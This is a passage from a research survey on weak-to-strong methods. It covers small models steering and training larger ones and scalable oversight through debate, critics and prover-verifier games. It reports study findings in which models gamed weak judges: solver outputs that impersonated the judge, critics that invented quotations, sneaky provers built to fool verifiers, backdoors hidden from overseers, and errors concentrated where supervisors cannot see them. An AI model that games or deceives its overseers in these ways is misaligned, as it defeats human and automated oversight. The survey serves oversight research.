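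To train the correctors, Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 and two other large models rewrite sentences from several targets, telling them to "rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good". They tested mathematics on 700 questions from the three easiest levels of MATH, with GPT-4 checking the answers. They report that Llama 3 70B solved 47.1% alone, and that an 8-billion-parameter corrector added 3.5 points, or about 25 questions. Llama 3 8B solved only 13.8% alone and gained 6.1 points from a 2-billion-parameter corrector and 11.3 from an 8-billion-parameter one.

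A corrector as large as the 70B target improved it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds, hardly more than the small corrector did. Lou and colleagues think this suggests that correction mostly draws out what the target already knows. But all the correctors were trained on sentences that larger models had rewritten, and a small model may have learned enough from them to solve many of these questions itself.

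In one of Lou and colleagues' variants, the corrector takes over after a set number of rounds and finishes the solution alone. This did better than the standard method when there were few rounds, and about as well when there were many. It beat the unaided target even with a single round, but the corrector then wrote nearly everything. The corrector may therefore not be the weaker model on these questions, though Lou and colleagues give no score for it working by itself.

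## Weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains the larger model on weak outputs

Steering requires running the weaker model on every new question. If the stronger model is instead trained on the weaker one's outputs, the guidance becomes part of its weights and the weaker model is no longer needed. Burns and colleagues studied this kind of training as an analogy for a problem in oversight. People may one day have to supervise systems whose work they can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. In the experiments, a small model stood in for those people and a larger model for the system.

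### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues call the weak model the supervisor and the strong one the student. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its answers are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned the student on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the student on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

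They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

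The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
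| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The poor result on the last task matters most for oversight, because developers train chatbots with models that predict people's preferences. On chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, which is also discouraging for supervising much stronger systems.

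Burns and colleagues improved some of these results, though no method worked on all three tasks. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, improved the results.

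### Why a student can beat its supervisor

The student has usually learned the relevant concept before it sees weak labels. On many of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the labels mainly had to indicate which of its abilities the student should use.

The supervisor's mistakes can also be hard to learn. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80% right. A larger model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones can use that ability to predict most of the labels. If the small model's errors come from misreading hundreds of unusual words, the larger model would need a lot of data to learn them all. But if the small model always treats sarcasm as praise, the larger model may well learn that single rule along with the task.

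Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But students of much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to fit their supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. With unlimited weak labels, a student trained to match them should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly.

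These results may overstate how well models would generalise from human supervision. Future models will probably know a lot about how people think, which could make human errors easier for them to copy than a small model's. The students' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model won't have superhuman examples to learn from.

The supervisor also contributes knowledge, since it has trained on correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. It suggests that the student can combine its own knowledge with different knowledge from the supervisor.

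### A theoretical account

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor, called the misfit:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

The remainder ε is zero when the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Suppose the true value is 10, and the supervisor predicts either 7 or 11, with equal probability, depending on which examples it trained on. Its squared error is 9 or 1, an average of 5. A student that predicts 9 in both cases has a squared error of 1. The average squared difference between student and supervisor is 4, which equals the student's improvement over the supervisor. The student's remaining error comes from the supervisors' tendency to guess too low, which averaging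 can't remove.

Disagreeing with its supervisor isn't enough for a student to outperform it, because a student that guesses at random also disagrees but has a large ε. Xu and colleagues prove that in one form of linear regression, ε shrinks to zero as the student grows while the misfit stays positive. Unlike earlier proofs, their inequality doesn't assume that the student can represent the correct answer exactly. However, it holds on average over the randomness in training both models, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular student will outperform its supervisor.

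### When weak labels mislead

Weak labels can fail when a task has a misleading shortcut, such as telling cows from camels by whether the background is a pasture or a desert. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) compares the share of unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's labelled data and in the student's unlabelled data. If the two shares are equal, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

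For example, suppose unusual pictures make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's. If unusual and ordinary pictures differ enough, the student does worse than its supervisor on a balanced test, however many weak labels it gets. The supervisor is most reliable on the mix of pictures it trained on, and the student learns the extra errors the supervisor makes on a different mix. The proof is for linear regression with fixed features, but experiments on image classification gave similar results. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the loss, without requiring anyone to mark the unusual pictures.

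Choosing the most accurate supervisor doesn't solve the problem either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example in which supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. One way to get these numbers is to split the supervisor's error into parts of 4 and 1 and assume that the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can't represent the larger part, it inherits only the smaller one, and its error is 3. If it can't represent the smaller part, it inherits the larger one, and its error is 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

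Unlabelled data may not reveal which case applies. In another of the paper's examples, training on one supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other, and the two situations can't be told apart without correct labels. A few correct labels can be enough to decide between supervisors. These results assume squared error and a linear student, so they show what can go wrong but don't predict how often it happens in fine-tuning a language model.

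### Training on a weak model's reasoning

A reasoning model's output contains more than a label, and a chain of thought can be useful even if its answer is wrong. In an example from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a weak model set up a solution properly but made numerical mistakes. A stronger model trained on the weak model's solutions kept the structure and got the calculations right. Its answer was 984 tokens, compared with 307 before training.

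The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Each wrote one solution to every problem in the harder levels of the MATH training set, and larger Qwen2.5 models trained on those solutions. Some students saw all the solutions and others only those with correct answers. These are the MATH-500 scores, in percent:

| Student | Supervisor (its own score) | Student before training | Trained on all solutions | Trained on correct solutions | Reinforcement learning |
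|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B (32.2) | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B (59.0) | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B (59.0) | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5B (59.0) | 60.4 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports in its abstract that weak supervision recovers "close to 94%" of the gains of reinforcement learning. That figure comes from the second row, where correct solutions raised the score by 18.8 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 20. With the same supervisor, the 14B student recovered 75% of the gain and the 32B student 72%. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7B student scored slightly higher with weak supervision than with reinforcement learning (50.8% against 49.3%), while the 32B student scored much lower (50.9% against 59.6%).

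Training on all the 0.5B supervisor's solutions lowered the 7B student's score by 8 points, while training on only those with correct answers raised it by 9. The method saves computation, but like reinforcement learning, it needs known answers to identify the correct solutions.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to present an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.1% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. After training on the 1.5B supervisor's correct solutions, it scored 33.3%.

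### Why ThinkLogit's control looks so different

In a control experiment for ThinkLogit, which adjusts a larger model's next-token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning. They used 10,000 correct solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that served as the guide:

| System | AIME 2025 | Tokens per answer | AMC23 | Tokens per answer |
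|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Target trained on the guide's solutions | 8.3 | 1,535 | 61.6 | 1,040 |
| ThinkLogit | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training the large model to copy the guide's reasoning doesn't make it better at solving problems. The AIME scores support this, but on AMC23, the trained model came within two correct answers of the steered model out of 320, and used a quarter as many tokens.

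AMC23 is the only test on which both studies report results for Qwen2.5-32B, and the trained models scored almost the same. The student in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reached 62.5% after training on correct solutions from a 1.5B model, and Zhang and colleagues' student reached 61.6%. But the same untrained model scored 42.5% in the first study and 57.2% in the second, so the gain was 20 points in the first and about 4 in the second. Different prompts or ways of extracting answers could explain much of this difference. Chance could too, because the first study sampled only one answer to each of the 40 problems.

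The supervisors were also trained differently. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned by imitating a much larger model's long solutions, while the other study's supervisors developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning. Perhaps reasoning that a small model developed itself is easier for a larger model in the same family to learn, but neither study tests this.

Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned control made no progress on AIME 2025, although fine-tuning can teach Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length. Another version of the model reached 25.4% on this test after training on only 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The control's answers grew by only 432 tokens, which suggests that it didn't learn to reason at length as the guide does. The training may have been too light, or selecting correct solutions may have favoured short answers to easier problems. This one training run doesn't establish that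 steering generally works better than training.

### Learning from disagreement with a weak model

A weak model can help train a student that never imitates it. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) compares the student's next-token probabilities with those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has no specialised mathematical training. It then trains the student only on tokens where the KL divergence between the two models exceeds 0.4, about a fifth of the total. These tokens tend to come at demanding steps such as calculations.

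At each selected step, the program divides the student's probability for each token by the weak model's and trains the student towards the tokens with the highest ratios. Suppose the student gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the weak model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.56, so the program selects this step. The ratios are 0.63 for A and 8 for B, which normalise to training targets of 0.07 and 0.93. Training therefore pushes the student towards B, although it originally gave A the higher probability.

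This method applies contrastive decoding to training and has the same weakness, because a token that only the stronger model considers may be wrong. Wang and colleagues train without the correct answers. To limit the risk, they use easy word problems from GSM8K and only the first 128 tokens of each solution, where mistakes are less common. They also ignore any token less than a fifth as probable as the student's first choice.

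The results depend heavily on whether the student has already been instruction-tuned. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 42.4% to 54.2%, and the 7B version from 50.0% to 54.7%. The instruction-tuned versions of the same models hardly changed, going from 67.7% to 67.8% and from 73.2% to 72.7%. As with many steering methods, the training seems mostly to bring out abilities that instruction tuning brings out anyway. Training the 7B model took only 45 minutes, though, compared with 9.5 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, which gave a similar average.

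### Turning a weak model's progress into a training signal

Two methods from 2026 use the change that training produced in a small model. Both extend on-policy distillation, the approach behind critique distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student learns to match a supervisor's next-token probabilities on answers the student generated. A weak supervisor can hold the student back because the student is trained to match it.

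Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, replace the supervisor with an artificial one, whose logits are

student's original logits + α × (better small model's logits − worse small model's logits)

This is the ThinkLogit formula, used to set a training target instead of to generate answers. The method, W2S-OPD, works with any pair of small models in which one is better than the other. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three kinds of pair and tested it on four mathematics contests and three sets of programming problems:

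| System | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B experts trained by reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student after ordinary distillation from the experts | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B experts and their original versions | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD, untrained 4B and 0.6B models | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD, one 4B model with correct and wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

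The 8B student ends up better at mathematics than the 4B expert, but the expert started out far better than the student. The fifth row is a better test of weak supervision, because both small models are worse than the student. The student still gains 6 points in mathematics, though nearly half of the total improvement comes from one of the four contests. The last row also uses a weaker model, but the hints depend on knowing the correct solution.

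The reasoning behind ThinkLogit's formula also applies to this training. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) shows that the best distribution the student can reach is exactly the one logit arithmetic produces. Even perfect training of this kind would therefore only reproduce the steered model, though the small models would no longer have to run. Yu and colleagues' main comparisons leave out the steered model, so they don't show how much training gains or loses relative to it.

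On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, gives the weak model a smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each token, the rewards imply a direction g in which to change the student's logits, and the small model's own training gives another direction, d, scaled to a length of one. OPRD strengthens the part of g that lies along d:

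new direction = g + λ(d · g)d

With λ = 0.5, g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the new direction is (4.5, 4). If g is (−3, 4), so that the rewards favour moving away from the small model's change, the new direction is (−4.5, 4) and the student moves away faster. If g is zero, the new direction is also zero. The small model therefore affects how quickly the student moves along d, but the rewards still determine the goal.

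Park and colleagues compared several methods using 4B supervisors and 8B students. These scores are averages over AIME 2024 and two kinds of logic and text puzzle:

| System | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Weak supervisors | 44.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the supervisors' correct solutions | 48.6 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast a student learned as well as its final result. Park and colleagues report that, across their experiments, OPRD reached the supervisor's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone, and that each update took about 12% longer. These figures exclude the reinforcement learning that the small model needed first. That earlier training adds little extra computation if a developer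 already has a trained small model and wants to train its successor, which is the use Park and colleagues have in mind.

The small model's change can include habits that don't help the student. On one puzzle, the small model had learned to write much shorter answers. The OPRD student shortened its answers too and stopped improving at 52.5%, below the score from reinforcement learning alone. When Park and colleagues measured the small model's change from a point after its answers had already become short, the student reached 89.5%.

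OPRD also can't help if every answer the student tries gets the same reward, because g is then zero. Since it needs a way to check answers, it addresses the cost of training more than the oversight of work that nobody can check.

### Training compared with steering

Training takes more compute than steering at the start, but less for each answer afterwards. ThinkLogit's two small models add about 10% to the number of parameters that run for each token. If the compute per answer rises in proportion, a training run that takes as much compute as a million answers will have saved that much after ten million answers of the same length. Steering may take less compute overall if the model answers few questions or the guide will soon be out of date.

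Access to the larger model's weights often determines the choice between training and steering, since only training requires it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a smaller model on a user's own device could steer a central model without exposing the private data behind its guidance.

Steering is easy to undo or adjust, since a user can turn the guide off, change its strength or use a different one for each question. A developer can undo training by returning to an earlier copy of the model, or by removing the added weights if they were kept separate, as in LightReasoner. But this removes everything the model learned from that training, and there is no equally simple way to remove one unwanted behaviour and keep the rest.

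Training a larger model on a weaker model's outputs can spread the weaker model's mistakes to every later answer, including answers on other subjects, while steering limits them to the answers the weaker model helps produce. But training combines many examples, so scattered errors may partly cancel out. Steering does not average errors in this way, and a single bad suggestion can ruin an answer. Training therefore handles random errors better than steering does, but is riskier when the weaker model makes the same mistake consistently.

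## Scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge evaluates the larger model

A weak model's hints or labels can make a strong model's answers better on average, but someone relying on a particular answer also needs to know whether to accept it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The usual approach is to make checking easier. For example, a judge who couldn't write a proof may still be able to check one step if someone points to it. Most researchers hope to use the judge's verdicts as rewards for training the stronger model, though many experiments measure only how accurate the verdicts are.

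### Four ways to help a judge

- Consultancy: One strong model argues for an answer. The judge asks it questions for a fixed number of rounds, then accepts or rejects the answer. In the standard test, researchers assign the model the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.
- Debate: Two strong models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend.
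- Assisted critique: One strong model answers, another looks for faults, and the judge reads both before deciding. The comments go from a strong model to a weak judge, the reverse of weak critics advising a strong target.
- Prover-verifier games: Researchers train a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then train a large prover to write solutions that the verifier accepts, including deliberately wrong ones. They retrain the verifier on these and repeat.

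Consultancy is mainly a baseline that stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates an answer and nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

### Debate and consultancy in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 two-answer questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

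Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50% in this test. The judge answering alone is a stronger baseline. Debate improved on it for every judge except Gemma 7B in the three tasks where only the debaters could read the article a question was about. All the judges did even better when they read the article themselves, so the debates may have helped mainly by passing on information.

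When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. On text questions of this kind, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Judges often failed to use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 the cause was the judge's faulty logic, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

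Average accuracy can also be misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose which side to argue on these text questions, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be equally accurate but never catch an error. In consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In debate, they accepted somewhat fewer correct answers but rejected far more wrong ones.

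### Training a large model to write solutions that a small one can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow. The model's score on grade-school mathematics rose, but human checkers given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions.

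In their alternative, each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover is then told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, and a sneaky one for wrong, convincing solutions. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution. The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution, however persuasive (soundness).

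Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. The small verifier had changed how the much larger prover writes. This resembles steering, except that it changes the larger model's weights.

The clearer solutions were less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. In their experiment, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people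 found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The verifier has to be the right size. Kirchner and colleagues got similar training behaviour from verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. (They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings in either case.)

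### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results of 2024. Judges saw a problem and a stronger model's answer, with nothing hidden. A second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

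| Stronger model and judge | Solved alone (%) | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7, 65.2 | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5, 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5, 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7, 59.0 | 1.4 | 82 → 31 |
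| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

(The last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic had no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. Both conditions failed together, so five pairs are too few to separate their effects. In the successful pairs, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so assisted critique would have done as well as a full debate.

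People may benefit from debate where some AI judges don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but was near 50% after consultancy. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

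Weak judges may also need a simpler format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### Using debate as a source of rewards

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail on answers from a model trained to maximise its scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge while training the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger model solved mathematics problems in one role and criticised the solutions in another. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's was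 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the rewards came from correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The judge solves only 66.7% of these problems, so its verdicts helped train a model that is more accurate than the judge.

The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

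The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it had made no difference with the normal judge.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

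Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer with rating G and an opponent with rating H. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues studied how a model's skill rating at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In a game of hiding backdoors in code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mostly because more of their backdoors worked.

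They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points above it in general ability, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other games, and these rates fell when the overseen model was stronger still. Debate may have scored higher partly because of its format, since a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time. Adding models to the chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

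It is unclear how much the gap between judge and model matters apart from the judge's own ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models using various judges' verdicts on arithmetic solutions. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations), but Wang couldn't separate this effect from that of the gap. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model being trained, so the study provides little evidence about much weaker overseers.

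A weaker judge can sometimes be effective if it comes from a different model family or has a narrower task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, models of the same size from different families detected errors as well as a much stronger model did, but stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a model extracts individual facts from an agent's record, and a logic program determines whether they satisfy the rules, which must be stated formally. With this method, even a 7-billion-parameter judge stayed above 90% accuracy at detecting deception by agents of up to 72 billion parameters, while ordinary AI judges got worse as the agents grew.

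### Improving an answer and certifying it

Steering and oversight both use a weak signal, but they differ in when it arrives, what it produces and how the experiments use known answers:

| Method | When the weak model acts | What it produces | Use of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLogit | While the target writes | A changed answer | Scoring, and training the guide in the DPO version |
| Spectral Orthogonal Exploration | Partway through a solution | A changed answer | Scoring, and choosing which solutions to interrupt |
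| Weak critiques of a frozen target | Between drafts | A revised answer | Scoring |
| Debate with assigned sides | After the arguments | A verdict | Scoring, and ensuring that one side is right |
| Debate training | After each training answer | A verdict and a changed model | Scoring |
| Prover-verifier games | After each training solution | A verdict and a changed model | Scoring, and training both models |

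Suppose a guide raises a target's accuracy from 70% to 80%. A user still can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the 20% that are wrong. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, about 95% of the answers it accepts are right, so its verdict is useful. But if the judge can't detect the remaining errors, it may accept 90% of the wrong answers too. Then 80% of the accepted answers are right, which is the same accuracy as without the judge.

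Repeated questioning helps only if the judge has some chance of noticing the error. *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out a formal theory in which a false claim that survives each round with probability at most q survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.5, five rounds reduce this to about 3%. An AI judge working near the limit of its ability isn't guaranteed to keep q below 1. If it can't recognise a certain kind of flaw at all, q is 1 for that flaw and extra rounds don't help.

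Gains from steering show that a cooperative target can make good use of weak input. They shouldn't be treated as evidence about oversight, mainly because the target in these experiments is trying to solve the problem and researchers can count its mistakes with an answer key. An overseer has no answer key, and oversight must work even when errors are hidden or the target isn't trying to help. A target that used every hint on ordinary problems could show a large average gain even if it concealed faults in a few important ones.

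Debate experiments come closer to testing this because some of the models argue for wrong answers. But those models are told to do so, and the 2024 study notes that training for honesty may make them worse at arguing for wrong answers. In the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

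### Errors beyond the supervisor's knowledge

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined where a strong model goes wrong when a weak one supervises it. The weak model labelled which of two replies was more harmless, and the strong model trained on those labels. In some runs, the researchers added a conflicting goal, either by rewarding harmful choices directly or by also training the model to be helpful. The strong model then got some cases wrong that it had got right without the conflict.

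The deception score is the share of these new errors that occur where the strong model knows the right answer and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as knowing the answer if it is at least 75% confident after training on correct labels. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 are of this kind, the score is 0.3. Scores in the first set of experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose with the capability gap between supervisor and student, and placing an intermediate model between the two lowered them somewhat.

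The word "deception" suggests intent, which the score doesn't measure. A wider gap also means more cases that only the strong model reliably gets right, although Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than their number. Another possible explanation is that the weak labels are least reliable on those cases, so a competing goal can more easily change the strong model's choice. Training only on labels that were correct and confident didn't help, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. But that filter also removes the cases the weak model doesn't reliably get right, leaving the strong model with no direct training on them. Whatever the cause, many of the errors occur where the weak model is least able to detect them, so its own tests would make the strong model look better than it is.

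### The case for directing a willing model

Directing a capable and willing model is arguably already a useful form of oversight. Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone, without needing a method to certify each of its replies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes the related point that a weaker system able to judge a stronger one accurately could also give it feedback that improves its work.

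The reply is strongest where the target's failures are honest mistakes, such as a forgotten requirement, and where someone can test the result. A weak critic can help a target fix a program, and tests can then show whether it works on the cases they cover. A research plan or a safety argument has no such tests. The weak critic may still improve it, but the user has to trust that the target acted on the advice in good faith and that neither model missed a serious flaw.

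## What happens when the weaker model's guidance is wrong

A larger model that follows the smaller model's guidance can still perform worse, because the guidance may be wrong. The overall effect depends on how many of the larger model's errors the guidance corrects and how many of its right answers it makes wrong.

### The break-even rule

Xie and colleagues' formula for repeated criticism also applies to a single round of any kind of guidance. If the target is right with probability p by itself, and guidance repairs a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b, accuracy changes by

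(1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a smaller model's guidance corrects a fraction a of the larger model's wrong answers and makes a fraction b of its right answers wrong. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a larger model that is right 70% of the time gains 2.5 percentage points, while one that is right 95% of the time loses 3.75. The same guidance can help one model and harm a more accurate one, because the more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The break-even accuracy is a / (a + b), or 80% here. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a must be at least 19 times b to avoid a loss.

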